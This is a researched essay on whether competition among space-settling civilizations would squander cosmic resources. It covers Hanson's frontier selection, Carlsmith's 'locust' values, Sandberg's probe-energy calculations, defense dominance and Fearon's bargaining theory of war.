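Ten years later, in *The Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier*, Hanson described the same settlers as they might live a million years from now. They are "rapacious" because they strip an oasis without caring what happens there after their seeds have left. They are "hardscrapple" because they can spare little for luxuries. Hanson thinks they could still find value and happiness in such a life, as people did through most of history.

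In this part of the model, most colonists sooner or later fall behind through bad luck. Lineages that give up too easily vanish from the area near the front, so selection favors those that will risk a very slow trip for a chance at a very fast one. Others have already taken the best oases by the time they arrive, so they also spend more on scouting, maneuvering, fighting and defense, and the race starts to resemble an ordinary arms race.

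Some colonists might drop out of the race and stay where they are. A lineage can remain competitive for a long time even if it occasionally leaves a few people behind at oases far from the front, because this takes almost none of its resources. Those people could then fill the region with life. They would also be fairly safe, since Hanson expects that even a moderately developed oasis could defend itself with far fewer resources than an attacker would need to conquer it, although long-range weapons might destroy it. These settlers' goals could be almost anything, because selection has little effect on them.

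This weakens the case for near-total loss. Hanson pointed out in his earlier paper that most of the settled volume eventually lies far behind the frontier. If people there live securely on what the first wave left, the race has used up the most easily consumed resources everywhere but has not determined how people use the rest. Hanson makes only a modest claim for the scenario, which is that there is at least a 5% chance his assumptions fit at least 5% of our descendants.

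### The same selection without spaceships

In open-ended competition, the survivors are those that spend the most on competing. Differences in growth are enough to cause this, even without seeds or a frontier. In Christiano's example, people own 99% of the wealth and an unaligned AI owns 1%. Suppose both earn 3% a year, and the AI reinvests everything while people consume a tenth of their returns, so that their wealth grows 2.7% a year. People own about 84% of the total after 1,000 years, about 22% after 2,000 years, and only 1.5% after 3,000 years. They are far richer than at the start, and nobody has robbed them. If growth reaches a limit early enough, they keep most of their share.

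In *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004), the philosopher Nick Bostrom contrasts *eudaemonic* agents, who care about things such as love, art and play, with agents who only maximize their own spread. The second kind might be *uploads*, human minds running on computers, which copy themselves freely and hand more and more of their thinking to specialized software, until perhaps nothing conscious is left. Eudaemonic agents could lose their property to such competitors and die out, or they could keep it but own an ever smaller fraction of the world. Bostrom calls even the milder outcome a disaster, because the competitors would use up resources that could have served a better purpose.

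He is less sure what would happen in an open war over resources. Such a war would bring heavy spending on arms and protection, casualties, and lost cooperation. But he sees no reason why all the eudaemonic agents should be on one side. Alliances would probably be mixed, and some eudaemonic agents could end up in the winning alliance with their safety permanently guaranteed.

Bostrom also notes that states can feel this pressure long before selection eliminates the less competitive ones. A state that expects to lose to a more single-minded rival may immediately cut back on everything except security. If so, the share of wealth spent on security could rise within years.

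Scott Alexander's essay *Meditations on Moloch* (2014) popularized this kind of argument. One of his examples is a lake with a thousand fish farms. Each farm earns $1,000 a month, but its waste costs every farm $1 a month, so no farm makes a profit. A filter costs $300 a month. If every farm runs one, each earns $700, but a farm that switches its filter off while the others keep theirs running earns $999. The farmers may all end up without filters or profits, though none wanted that. Bad incentives cause this outcome, as in the contest models. Selection plays no part, because the farmers would be stuck even if no farm ever went out of business.

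Alexander thinks that spare resources, physical limits and coordination keep such traps from taking full effect, and that technology will weaken all three. Kaj Sotala had made a similar point about AI in *Technology will destroy human nature* (2012). He feared that AI systems with no duty to respect human life and property could defeat the ones built to protect people. He compared this to Spiegelman's monsters, strands of viral RNA that lost most of their genes in a laboratory because shorter strands copied faster.

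Nintil's *Slaying Alexander's Moloch* objects that Alexander seems to assume people are 100% selfish, and argues that much of the pessimism disappears if they are 95% selfish. This is a fair reply to the fish farmer example, but a weaker one where selection operates, because selection would remove the 5% of unselfishness the reply depends on.

In the Hear This Idea interview *Guive Assadi on Whether Humanity Will Choose Its Future*, the researcher Guive Assadi offers the spread of farming as a historical precedent. On a popular account, farming made life worse than it had been under hunting and gathering, with more disease and slavery. It spread anyway because it fed more people per acre, and the more numerous farmers could outfight their neighbors. Even if this account is right, it concerns living standards and doesn't show how much farmers spent on fighting.

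Over the past two centuries, however, economies have grown faster than populations, and most people now live well above subsistence. Assadi thinks this could end if technology approaches its physical limits while digital minds can copy themselves at will. Until then, people can keep many habits that don't help them survive.

### Races that one side enjoys

In July 2025 the philosopher Joe Carlsmith gave a talk on whether good values can survive competition. He complained that discussions of the subject, including Alexander's essay, don't distinguish races that every side regrets from races in which one side likes what the others call waste.

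In ordinary arms races, the participants regret the waste. The same would be true of a race for the stars between people and an AI that wants only paperclips. Burning a galaxy for speed would leave the AI with less matter to make into paperclips, so it would rather that everyone slowed down. Carlsmith is fairly optimistic about such races, because nobody wants the waste and more capable rivals should be better at agreeing to avoid it.

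He is more worried about *locust* values, which favor expanding and consuming as fast as possible, with no further use for the resources. He came to regret the word because it suggests pests and because real locusts are stupid, while these expanders would have to be superintelligent to build good enough spaceships. In a podcast interview, ForeCast's *Consciousness and Competition*, he imagines that burning a galaxy very inefficiently could speed up the trip to the next one by 1%. This would be a terrible choice for a civilization with no competitors, since flying 1% faster only lets it reach about 3% more space in a given time. But against a rival heading for the same galaxy, 1% could decide who gets it. A locust would burn the galaxy without hesitation, so anyone else must either do the same and lose most of what they were racing for, or arrive second.

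The contest model shows why an agreement can't end an arms race with such a rival. Ordinary rivals would both have more butter if they disarmed, so each has a reason to sign. But a side that values the weapons themselves has no use for more butter, so signing would only take away something it wants. Its opponent can't safely disarm alone, and so keeps spending on arms for as long as that side has anything to spend.

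Some ruthless expanders don't fit this description. A rival that wants as much territory as possible still loses by spending on weapons, because it could have used those resources to expand elsewhere, so it might well accept a border. Such deals are always ruled out only if the rival values the burning or the arming for its own sake. When a listener pressed him, Carlsmith admitted that choosing such values for the example was a bit of a cheat.

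Even a rival that merely minds the waste of conflict less than others do is in a stronger bargaining position, Carlsmith told ForeCast, because it has less to fear if the talks fail. Other rivals may gain an edge because they are willing to lie and cheat, have no fragile human bodies to protect, or don't stop to think about whether they are doing something terrible. These advantages all count against Christiano's assumption that people can copy whatever works for an unaligned AI, because people could copy the strategy but would have to sacrifice more to do so.

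### What the argument needs

Selection needs many generations. In the example with jumps of 700 light-years, a lineage crosses a galaxy 100,000 light-years wide in about 140 generations, which is enough for small differences to add up. Hanson gets this result because he assumes that no seed can reliably travel a million light-years in one trip. If seeds could fly straight to distant galaxies, most places would be settled within a few generations of the first launch, and the settlers' values would be close to those of whoever made that launch.

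Values must also differ from one lineage to the next and pass from parent to offspring. Bostrom expects advanced beings to be able to copy themselves almost without error, but he doubts that this would keep their values fixed, because minds also change when they learn, grow and acquire new abilities. New mutations aren't strictly necessary either, because some people alive today would give up all leisure to multiply if they could, and selection could start from them. Hanson makes a similar point about the frontier, where one or two colonists determined to win whatever the sacrifice might be enough, given time.

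The most doubtful requirement is that spending more resources keeps increasing a lineage's advantage. That fails if seeds launched with few resources already fly at close to the maximum possible speed, as some commenters on Wei Dai's two-galaxy model suspected. A lineage that burns everything would then hardly gain on one that burns a hundredth as much. Carl Shulman, a researcher who has written on space settlement, has argued that colonists with humane values could keep up while giving up little. The race would then still select for people who set out early and don't stop, but not for those who use up everything on the way.

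Finally, the view assumes that nobody can stop the race. Hanson thinks a government could stop it while the region around Earth is still growing and inventing quickly, because it could overtake any early defectors with better ships. Once growth there slows and enough different colonists are far away and moving fast, neither threats nor rewards from home would reach them in time to matter.

### Who would create locusts

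None of these writers puts a probability on locust values. Carlsmith says the danger depends on how often such values would arise by default, and by what route. Few people would set out to build a mind that consumes galaxies for no purpose. A misaligned AI would be a locust only if its goal were growth or consumption itself, since almost any other goal gives it a reason to save resources.

A gradual route seems more likely. People and companies already seek power and growth as means to other ends. Those who come to want them for their own sake are less tempted to stop and enjoy what they have. This gives them a small advantage, which repeated selection could make large. Building AI systems to expand a business or a state, without telling them what the expansion is for, would speed this up considerably.

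If locusts mostly arise in this way, they usually result from long, unchecked races rather than cause them. Rivals who end their race early, while they all still regret it, might never face locusts. Carlsmith likewise thinks preventing locusts would be easier than bargaining with them later, but he finds the necessary restrictions on competition disturbing, because whoever enforced them would need great power over what kinds of minds others may create.

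He also doubts that a world of locusts would have to be worthless. Minds that intelligent might be conscious, if any mind that can model itself is conscious. Some of the resources they spent on racing would then support lives that could be worth living, as Hanson supposed of his frontier settlers. But selection would favor those lives only as long as they didn't slow anyone down in the race.

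## The view that protection stays cheap as wealth grows

Carl Shulman argued in 2012 that humane colonists can expand as fast as "locusts", colonists who put everything into expansion, until they reach the farthest galaxies within range, and only then turn to the things they value for their own sake. Locusts have an advantage only over colonists who stop to enjoy what they have before the expansion is over. If Shulman is right, and if moving fast and guarding claims both take few resources, then rivals will spend little compared with the wealth they are competing for.

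### Racing first and living later

Shulman imagined two civilizations that begin to spread from neighboring stars at about the same time. The Eudaimonians want to fill star systems with people who lead rich and happy lives, while the Locusts want only to expand. Both send out self-copying probes like Hanson's seeds. Each probe needs engines, fuel, factories and an enormous store of technical and astronomical data. The Eudaimonians add one instruction, either to start producing good lives once the race is over or to obey orders that arrive later from behind the frontier.

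Shulman guessed that this instruction might enlarge the data store by one part in a billion. The data make up a small part of the probe's mass, so he estimated that the probe would lose about one part in a trillion of its speed. Over 10 billion light-years, the Eudaimonians would fall a hundredth of a light-year behind the Locusts, a distance that a fast probe covers in four days. Uneven gaps between stars and a few unlucky collisions would matter far more.

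In an endless race, even a handicap this small would eventually shut out the slower probes, because the faster ones would surround them and claim everything beyond. But the expansion of the universe carries distant galaxies out of reach, which limits the race to a distance Shulman put at a small number of billions of light-years. Over that distance, selection would have little effect.

Hanson's frontier also depends on colonists whose values drift from those of their founders. Shulman replied that computers can compare redundant copies of their data and use error-correcting codes, which makes accidental mutation many orders of magnitude rarer than in living things. These methods preserve the original instruction, but they don't address Bostrom's worry that minds also change when they learn. Still, a probe that only waits for orders has less opportunity to change than a colony that thinks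 for itself.

The Eudaimonians would still burn some resources. While many empty galaxies lie ahead, a wasteful speedup can gain more than it uses up, so they would match the Locusts. As space fills up, each speedup wins fewer new places, so they would cut back well before the end. They would have no reason to burn the last oases, since nothing lies beyond them.

Hanson answered in the comments that the plan works for those who control a large part of the frontier at the start. But it takes a lot of foresight and self-control to compete as hard as everybody else and stop only when an oasis no longer matters to the race. Another commenter pointed out that programming patience into a probe is a different problem from finding a patient person. One commenter doubted that anyone would want to build such probes, because the builders would gain nothing from the good lives. But launching the first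 seeds takes a huge amount of resources, and few people would support a plan to fill the universe with machines that only copy themselves.

Shulman's argument is mainly about how resources are divided. He noted that an even split without waste could be half as good as owning everything. But if both sides burn most of the resources they pass in order to stay level, little will be left to split. How much they burn depends on the advantage extra resources give them, which is partly a question of physics.

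### What energy buys in a race

Sandberg (2018), in *Space races*, a report from the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, calculated how fast a civilization with mature technology could settle the universe. He assumed that it can turn matter into energy without loss. Suppose it has a mass *R*, builds probes from a fraction *f* of it, and uses the rest as fuel to launch them. The fuel provides (1 − *f*)*Rc*² of energy, where *c* is the speed of light. The probes need (γ − 1)*fRc*², where γ is the *Lorentz factor*, a measure of speed that equals 1 at rest and grows without limit as the speed approaches *c*. Setting the two equal gives γ = 1/*f*, and therefore a speed of

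*v* = *c*√(1 − *f*²).

The probes fly at 87% of the speed of light if half their mass is fuel. Raising the fuel share to 90% only increases their speed to 99.5% of the speed of light, and raising it to 99% increases it to 99.995%.

A probe also has to stop when it arrives. If it brakes with its own rocket, it must carry the braking fuel from launch, which makes it heavier. With a perfect rocket that turns matter into light, the probe must weigh at least 3.7 times as much as its payload at γ = 2, 5.8 times at γ = 3 and 19.9 times at γ = 10. With a fusion rocket, the factor is about 64,000 at γ = 2. Other braking methods, such as a magnetic sail that drags against thin gas, could reduce this extra mass.

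The table applies these formulas to a trip of a billion light-years with a perfect rocket, ignoring the expansion of the universe. The energy column gives the mass the civilization must convert into energy at launch.

| Lorentz factor | Launch mass per kg of payload | Launch energy per kg of payload | Arrival behind light |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3.7 kg | 3.7 kg | 155 million years |
| 3 | 5.8 kg | 12 kg | 61 million years |
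| 10 | 19.9 kg | 180 kg | 5 million years |
| 100 | 200 kg | 20,000 kg | 50,000 years |
| 1,000 | 2,000 kg | 2 million kg | 500 years |

Each tenfold increase in the Lorentz factor takes roughly a hundred times as much energy and removes 99% of the remaining delay. Each kilogram of fuel cuts the delay by about 250 years on average between γ = 10 and γ = 100, but by only about nine days between 100 and 1,000. Beyond 1,000, no amount of fuel can cut it by more than the remaining 500 years.

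Carlsmith's example of burning a galaxy to fly 1% faster is less alarming given these limits. A probe at γ = 10 is already within about half a percent of the speed of light, so it cannot go 1% faster, and the example works only for slower ships.

Dust and gas may hold probes to a lower top speed. Hitting a dust grain at these speeds causes an explosion, and Sandberg used the energy needed to break all of a probe's chemical bonds to estimate the greatest speed at which it could survive. For a grain of 2.5 millionths of a gram, which he considers a plausible common hazard, the limit for a 30-gram probe is only about 13% of the speed of light. A probe at γ = 2 would have to weigh at least 3.4 kilograms, and one at γ = 100 about 340 kilograms. Heavier probes can fly faster, but interstellar gas also heats them. A cube one meter across would reach the melting point of iron at about γ = 12, and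 a thin rod-shaped probe at about γ = 96. Gas between galaxies is much thinner, so on an intergalactic trip the heat matters most near the start and end.

Even without such limits, the fastest useful launch would need only a small part of the available resources. Sandberg calculates that at γ = 3.7, the mass and energy of one solar system could send thousands of tonnes of probes toward each of the roughly 10²² stars within reach. At an extreme γ of 100 million, where radiation left over from the Big Bang starts to slow a probe, a civilization would need to gather fuel from a region 464 times as wide as for γ = 2. That region has 100 million times the volume, but the solar system holds enough for a launch at γ = 2, so the faster launch would need the resources of at most 100 million solar systems.

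Sandberg therefore concludes that powering the expansion takes a very small part of the resources it reaches.

### The richer side takes everything

The fact that fast probes take few resources does not determine how two rivals would behave. If two groups launch from the same place at the same time, the one with more resources can send probes of the same mass to all the same destinations and make each slightly faster, so it arrives first everywhere. Suppose one group has 51% of the resources, the other has 49%, and the poorer group's probes fly at γ = 10. With more energy, the richer group's probes arrive about 350,000 years earlier over a billion light-years, and that group takes every destination.

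This race is almost perfectly decisive, in the sense used in contest models: a small lead in budget could win everything, and a small deficit could lose it. The earlier models predict heavy spending when two nearly equal rivals face such a contest, because each has a reason to move a little more of its wealth into the launch. Sandberg's small total is then a minimum, and the rivals could end up spending more as they try to outbid each other.

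The poorer side can give up most destinations and send faster probes to the few it wants most. The richer side can do the same if it finds out, so both have reason to keep their plans secret and choose targets unpredictably. The physical speed limit also helps the poorer side, because once its probes fly at the limit, the richer side can't outrun them. After that, according to Sandberg, winning may depend on luck. The richer side can still claim the safe targets and leave its rival to take risks on dangerous ones.

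A larger starting budget also matters less than it seems, because a group can gather more resources on the way. In one of Sandberg's examples, a group uses 80% of a solar system to reach a destination 200 light-years away in 240 years, travelling at 83% of the speed of light. Its rival can reach only 55% of the speed of light and would take 361 years. But if the rival first settles nearby stars and uses their resources for a faster launch, it can arrive in 214 years. To do this, it has to gather resources for at least 7 years and no more than 40. The first group could have prevented this by claiming the nearby stars itself.

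Waiting also makes more sense over long distances, because a small gain in speed can make up for a late start. Over a billion light-years, travelling faster by one billionth of the speed of light makes up for leaving a year later. Rivals who expect their technology to improve may do better to develop it than to use all their resources on an early launch. The weaker side would lose a race between fully developed rivals, so it has less reason to wait and might try to launch early and in secret.

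### Keeping a claim

Winning the race would be worth little if latecomers could take a settled star by force. Sandberg assumes that they can't, partly because the owner can make a *scorched-earth* threat. A civilization that can turn matter into energy can also destroy its own resources. If an invader is about to win, the owner can scatter everything useful, so the invader gains nothing from a long journey. An invader who wants resources and foresees this will stay at home. The owner then never has to carry out the threat, and protection uses almost none of its wealth.

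The owner's threat to burn the resources is most believable when the owner would lose everything anyway. If the invader offers to take only half, the owner does better to hand over that half than to burn everything. The threat also fails against an invader with other goals, as Sandberg notes. A locust might be pleased to see the resources burn, and a fanatic might want only the owner's death.

Distance protects owners even without such threats. In *War in space*, Wiblin describes AI researcher Beren Millidge's analysis of a war between the Milky Way and Andromeda, which are 2.5 million light-years apart. Each side uses the energy of every star in its galaxy and has the best technology that known physics allows.

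The most powerful weapon is a laser that combines the output of an entire galaxy and could destroy the Earth in microseconds. The target would get no warning, because nothing travels faster than light. But an attacker 2.5 million light-years away sees the target as it was 2.5 million years ago, and the beam takes another 2.5 million years to arrive. A habitat that changes course at random could by then be anywhere in a vast region, and a beam wide enough to cover that region would be too weak to do much damage.

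Fast projectiles can look for targets as they approach and correct their course. At 90% of the speed of light, though, they give a defender who sees the launch more than 250,000 years of warning. A small sideways push is enough to make them miss, and it takes far less energy than the launch did. Faster projectiles, at γ = 100, would give only about 125 years of warning, if they survived the trip.

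Invasion fleets do worst because they have to brake, their exhaust would be visible for thousands of years, and they would then face a defender with all its industry nearby.

Wiblin concludes that conquest would usually use up more resources than it could gain. Even an AI whose only goal is to make paperclips would end up with more of them by guarding its own galaxy than by attacking others. If so, whoever settles a galaxy first will probably keep it, and rivals will waste few of the universe's resources on conflict in the long run. A relatively brief race to settle galaxies, lasting a few million years, would decide who gets almost all of them.

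Such a universe has *defense dominance*, meaning that holders can protect resources for much less than it costs to take them. A commenter on Carlsmith's *Video and transcript of talk on can goodness compete* put the probability of this in space at about 80%, and inferred that leaving locusts unchecked would lose about 20% of the future's value on average. The inference assumes that all value is lost without defense dominance and none is lost with it. When asked for reasons, the commenter cited the distances in space and the cost of crossing them, but the 80% is one person's judgment and isn't based on a model.

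Defense dominance makes guarding a claim cheap, but it also raises the value of winning the race to make that claim. If whoever reaches a star first keeps it forever, the second to arrive gets nothing. Defense dominance therefore lowers total security spending only if racing is cheap too.

### Soft targets

Defense in Millidge's scenario requires more than weapons and sensors. Lasers can easily hit anything on a predictable path, including planets and the solar collectors that surround a star, so a careful civilization would pull the hydrogen out of its stars and spread it among billions of habitats that keep moving at random. Wiblin reports that this is somewhat less energy-efficient than leaving the collectors in place.

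Another comment under Carlsmith's talk turned this into an objection. If the most efficient structures in space can't dodge fast enough, owners would have to give them up to protect their wealth, which could make defense very expensive even when attacks rarely succeed. This may especially affect large minds, because their parts have to be close together to exchange signals quickly, and attackers would look for dense clusters.

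The rule for counting security spending includes this lost output, because owners would return to the efficient design if their rivals disappeared. If dispersal reduces useful output by a fifth, owners with no weapons have a security share of 20%, whether they hold one galaxy or a million. Losses of this kind grow in proportion to wealth, as the constant-share view predicts. Nobody seems to have calculated how large the loss from dispersal would be.

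Fear of attack could also make people use their resources too soon. A civilization might want to draw energy from a star over trillions of years, because a colder universe allows more computation for the same energy. A commenter on Shulman's post conceded that defense could interfere with such plans, though the owners could still use the resources quickly. Sandberg thinks the loss from using resources too early could be enormous, and cites earlier work he co-wrote that puts it as high as a factor of 10³⁰. If that figure is even roughly right, a rivalry that only makes everyone use resources sooner could waste far more than any fleet of probes.

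That is one reason Sandberg thinks settlement could do harm, even though he expects the expansion itself to take few resources. Like Hanson, he thinks nobody could enforce rules on distant colonies, so he warns that bad ground rules, or none, could lead to major waste.

### How much would a race burn?

Wei Dai proposed the two-galaxy model while arguing with the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt about how many resources an unrestrained race would consume. Greenblatt guessed that rivals who didn't negotiate would use only a small fraction of their resources, since that would be enough to launch an absurd number of probes at nearly top speed. He added that he had not looked into the question seriously and might be completely wrong.

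Wei Dai first answered with a passage from a language model, which he said matched his own understanding. According to the passage, the energy needed for a given increase in speed grows without limit near the speed of light, so rivals who want to stay ahead must burn nearly everything. The premise is correct, but it fits Greenblatt's view at least as well, because rivals have good reason to stop accelerating when extra speed takes enormous energy and brings almost no benefit. Another participant made this point and added that turning a star into fuel takes time, so by the time colonists have landed and collected enough energy for a powerful launch, the frontier may be too far away to catch.

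Wei Dai granted that more speed might stop being worth the resources, but suggested that a rival could use them to send more colony ships, with warships to escort them. In *Space races*, Sandberg also writes that very large numbers of probes could consume any amount of resources, and that this is rational when competitors have reached the speed limit and each extra probe works like a lottery ticket.

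This objection is serious because a contest could consume much of a star's value even if each ship takes little matter. Launching a 500-tonne payload at γ = 10 takes about 10⁸ kilograms of matter, including the probe, and a star like the Sun has a mass of 2 × 10³⁰ kilograms, so rivals would have to send about 10²² ships to burn half the value of one star. They might send that many if the chance of winning depends on each side's share of the ships, as in the ratio form. Equilibrium spending then depends on the star's value, not on how much matter each ship takes, so rivals would respond to more efficient ships by sending more of them. Greenblatt's conclusion therefore holds only if the benefit of adding ships falls off as quickly as the benefit of adding speed. That could happen if ships arrive far enough apart for the first to fortify the star before the others land.

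The total loss also depends on how many rounds the race has. In a bad case, rivals burn everything they hold to win the next ring of territory and stop only at the edge of the reachable universe. If the last jump takes them ten times as far from home, the space behind them is a thousandth of the total volume, so they have burned about 0.1% of all resources. If each jump covers 1% of the distance to the edge, the last ring contains about 3% of the volume, and they could have burned the other 97%.

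Wei Dai suspected that jumps would be short. Perhaps a colony can't usefully send ships farther than about ten times the typical distance between neighboring galaxies. Perhaps it can also harvest a star quickly, for instance by feeding it to small black holes and collecting the radiation. Colonies in the middle would then always have attractive targets ahead and plenty of fuel to reach them.

Sandberg's calculations give some support to longer jumps. The expansion of the universe gradually slows a probe relative to its surroundings, so slow probes gain a lot from stopping to refuel. At half the speed of light, a probe that launches once can reach about 4 billion light-years, and one that stops every billion years can reach about 7.5 billion. At 80% of the speed of light, the stops add 60% to the range. They add less and less as the probe approaches the speed of light, where the limit is about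 15 billion light-years. Fast probes therefore need few stops and have few opportunities to burn resources along the way.

Collisions could still force the jumps to be short. If a trip involves on average one fatal collision per probe, a civilization needs to send about three probes for one to survive. With an average of ten, it needs about 22,000, and with twenty, almost 500 million. A few probes are therefore enough up to a certain distance, but not far beyond it the number needed becomes impractical. That distance depends on how many larger grains drift through space and how well a probe can shield itself, and nobody knows either well.

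A participant whom others called Toby, apparently the philosopher Toby Ord, gave the most careful assessment. He had thought Hanson was probably right that uncoordinated settlement would squander most of the galaxy's resources, but after a year of looking into the question he put the probability at about 30%. One reason was that Hanson never estimated the fraction lost, so his papers are compatible with a loss of less than a millionth. For example, settlers might use up most of the starlight given off during the race, which would be a tiny share of the stars' energy. The Sun turns only about one part in 15 trillion of its mass into light each year, so colonists who used all of a star's light for a million years would take less than a ten-millionth of its energy.

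He also doubted that selection would have time to produce locusts within the galaxy, because settlers could probably reach every star in one or two jumps. He thought such selection was a bigger problem for settlement between galaxies. He had no firm view on fleets and battles over each new system, and saw no strong arguments either way.

His 30% is a reasonable estimate for a question that nobody has modeled in full. Given the physics, a pure speed race seems to use few resources. The case for heavy waste now rests mostly on rivals who fight by force of numbers, expand in many short jumps, and can consume stars quickly. Heavy waste requires all three conditions, which may hold.

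### Neighbors around one star

Distance protects owners, so they are least safe near home, where the race would begin. *3 stages of competition for the long term future* divides the competition into contests for the Earth, the solar system and the galaxy. It describes an open contest for the galaxy as a failure of civilization, because conflict and wasted resources would follow. It focuses mainly on the second contest, for the Sun's energy.

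The prize in that contest is a *Dyson swarm*, a vast number of solar collectors orbiting the Sun. The first collectors power the mining and manufacturing that produce more collectors, so the swarm grows slowly at first and then very fast. In a model that *3 stages* discusses, 99% of the mining happens in the last 4 of 31 years. *3 stages* itself estimates that the area of collectors grows about eightyfold in the first four years. If someone started with $500 million, a rival who noticed four years later would need $40 billion to catch up. Rivals could also shade other collectors by placing their own closer to the Sun, though only as close as the machinery could withstand the heat.

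Commenters doubted that anyone would get such a head start. One expected every side with the necessary technology to start growing immediately, since waiting a year would mean falling hopelessly behind. Another thought the required research would be larger than the Apollo program and therefore impossible to hide.

In either case, cheap defense between galaxies does little to protect neighbors who share a star from one another. They might spend a large part of their wealth defending against and fighting one another for decades, but that would be a minute fraction of everything they could eventually own. Even a war that consumed the whole solar system would use up one star out of 10²², as long as someone survived to settle the rest. Who wins matters more, because a single winner would face no rivals in the race that follows.

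### Vacuum decay

Some dangers don't become more manageable with distance. Physicists don't know whether empty space is in its most stable state. If it isn't, a sufficiently violent event could start *vacuum decay*, a bubble of altered physics that spreads at the speed of light and destroys everything it reaches. No shield would stop it, and no warning could arrive before it. The commenter who put defense dominance at 80% also estimated, based on what well-informed people had said, a roughly 40% chance that someone in our universe could trigger vacuum decay.

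The commenter saw no contradiction between the two figures. Defense dominance concerns attempts to take resources, and vacuum decay would leave no resources for anyone. A rival who wants to own things has no reason to cause it but could still threaten to, and that threat might extract concessions that no fleet could win. People who would never carry out the threat can't use the same strategy. Not every possible agent wants to own things, and a few might want the destruction itself.

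Another comment on Carlsmith's page argues that even someone with few resources might be able to destroy everything, unless someone prevents it everywhere. In that case, neither wealth nor a large majority offers protection. The danger also grows with the number of independent places. Toby Ord points out that a galaxy with 100 billion settled systems would go through 100 billion centuries of such risk every century. If each system had only a one-in-a-trillion chance per century of causing the decay, the galaxy would face a risk of almost 10% per century.

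The resources needed for prevention would rise in proportion to the number of settled systems. A device that monitors for dangerous experiments might use only a trivial part of each star's output, so the share of resources spent on security could still be tiny. But the devices would have to work at every star, and rivals who do not trust one another would have to allow them into their systems.

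## The view that rivals will bargain the costs away

Rivals who could agree to let monitoring devices into their star systems could also agree not to race or fight. In Wei Dai's two-galaxy contest, each player burns a quarter of a galaxy and finishes with three quarters of one, so any peaceful division that gives each player more than that leaves both better off. On this view, capable rivals will find such a division before they start to race or fight.

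*Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon 1995) gives the standard version of the argument. Two states can split $100 if they agree on how. Either can instead start a war, which costs each side $20 and gives each an even chance of winning the whole $100. War is worth $30 to each side on average, so both prefer any split that gives each more than $30.

More generally, suppose side A would win a war with probability *p*, and the war would cost the two sides *c*_A and *c*_B, measured as fractions of the prize. If neither side likes risk for its own sake, both prefer peace whenever A's share lies between

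*p* − *c*_A and *p* + *c*_B.

This interval is the *bargaining range*. It widens as war gets more expensive, and also when the two sides dislike risk. Fearon notes an exception for a state that enjoys fighting for its own sake. For all other states, an explanation of why they fought has to show why they failed to reach a deal, not only that each side expected to gain from war.

### Why deals fail

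Each side knows things about its own army and resolve that the other does not. Suppose both states in the $100 example are sure they would win. Each then values war at $80, and no split of $100 gives both $80. If they pooled what they knew, rational rivals should agree on the odds and find a split that both prefer to war. But each gets better terms by looking stronger than it is, so neither has much reason to believe the other. Revealing military plans to prove strength can also weaken a state. Fearon points out that before the war of 1904, Japan could not persuade Russia of its strength by announcing it, and that explaining how it planned to win would have made winning less likely.

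Rivals who agree on each side's odds of winning a fight may still not trust each other to keep a bargain. Fearon compares them to two gunslingers. Each would most like to shoot the other in the back, but both prefer living in peace to a gunfight. Without a sheriff, neither can credibly promise not to shoot. Repeated dealings don't help, because a gunslinger who is betrayed once is dead and can't retaliate.

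The gunslingers' problem arises when striking first improves a side's chances by more than the two sides' combined costs of war. In the $100 example, the combined costs are 40% of the prize. If the attacker wins 60% of the time, peace can hold as long as each side gets at least $40. If the attacker wins 75% of the time, each side would need at least $55 not to attack, and together that is more than the $100 available. Fearon doubts that first-strike advantages have often been this large, since Europe lived in peace for years with the same weapons it used in 1914. He thinks they more often narrow the range of deals both sides would accept, which makes the other problems harder to solve.

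Shifts in power create a similar difficulty, which Fearon's model can illustrate with made-up numbers. Two states dispute a territory that yields 100 a year, and each year's delay makes income worth 10% less to them, so owning the territory forever is worth 1,000. War costs each side 100. The declining state would win 60% of the time today but only 20% of the time from next year on. If it fights now, it can expect 500. If it waits, the rising state can offer it the whole 100 this year but will then leave it only 10 a year, which matches what it could expect from fighting later. Waiting is therefore worth at most 190. Both states would prefer a permanent promise of 55 a year to a war, but the rising state would have no reason to keep that promise once it was strong.

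The declining state in this example attacks because it fears the peace it would have to accept later. Fearon quotes the historian A. J. P. Taylor, who thought every great-power war from 1848 to 1918 started this way. The same problem could arise wherever rivals' wealth grows at different rates. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies Fearon's analysis to AI and argues that private information and especially commitment problems create a significant risk of pre-emptive war.

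Some prizes are hard to divide, such as a throne or a holy site. Fearon considers this a weak explanation for war, because rivals can pay each other, trade one issue for another, take turns or draw lots. Mafia families have apparently used lotteries to allocate construction contracts. Powell (2006) argues that indivisible prizes are another commitment problem. Rivals could settle their claims to a throne by lottery if they trusted the loser to accept the result.

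### Commitments and abundance

If broken promises are the main obstacle, technology might remove that obstacle. Carlsmith hopes that more advanced rivals will be able to make credible, stable commitments, although he admits that this would be hard to achieve. Such commitments would directly solve the gunslingers' problem and the declining state's problem. Rivals could also reduce the problem of private information if they could prove what weapons they had without revealing how to defeat them.

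Eric Drexler, best known for his early work on nanotechnology, adds that if technology is about to make everyone vastly richer, a secure share of the new wealth is worth far more than today's holdings, and a bigger share adds comparatively little. He uses the word "Paretotopian" for futures that almost everyone would find much better than the present.

Larger gains from technology can make rivals less willing to fight over them. Suppose each doubling of wealth is worth the same to its owner. Two rivals have one unit each, and new technology will raise the total to four units. They can split the total evenly or fight over the new wealth, with the winner taking all of it and the loser keeping only its original unit. An even split gives each rival two units, which is one doubling. Winning gives three units, or about 1.6 doublings, so a rival with a better than 63% chance of winning would rather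 fight. If the technology instead raises the total to 2,000 units, an even split is worth about ten doublings and winning about eleven, so a rival would need a better than 91% chance of winning to prefer fighting.

The argument that abundance gives rivals more reason to keep the peace fits people who want comfort and safety, but not owners who value the millionth unit of wealth as much as the first. Examples are an AI that wants paperclips and a philanthropist who wants as many good lives as possible. However rich the world becomes, such owners will prefer fighting to an even split once their chance of winning is about half. They still have Fearon's reason for peace, that war destroys part of what is being fought over, but abundance doesn't give them another.

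### Arming for a better deal

Rivals who settle peacefully avoid the destruction of war, but they may still spend money on weapons, because each side's share of the settlement depends on how well it would do in a fight.

Garfinkel and Skaperdas worked this out for the guns-and-butter model. The two sides first choose how many guns to build, then negotiate over the butter, and fight if the talks fail. Let *s* be the fraction of the butter that would survive a war. If both sides expect to fight, each spends *m*/(*m* + 1) of its resources on guns, or half at *m* = 1, as before. This share doesn't depend on *s*, because destruction lowers the benefit of another gun and the value of the butter given up for it in the same proportion.

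Now suppose the rivals settle, and each gets a share of the butter equal to its chance of winning. An extra gun then raises a side's share by as much as it would have raised its chance of winning, so each side still spends half its resources on guns. Settling saves only the butter that war would have destroyed.

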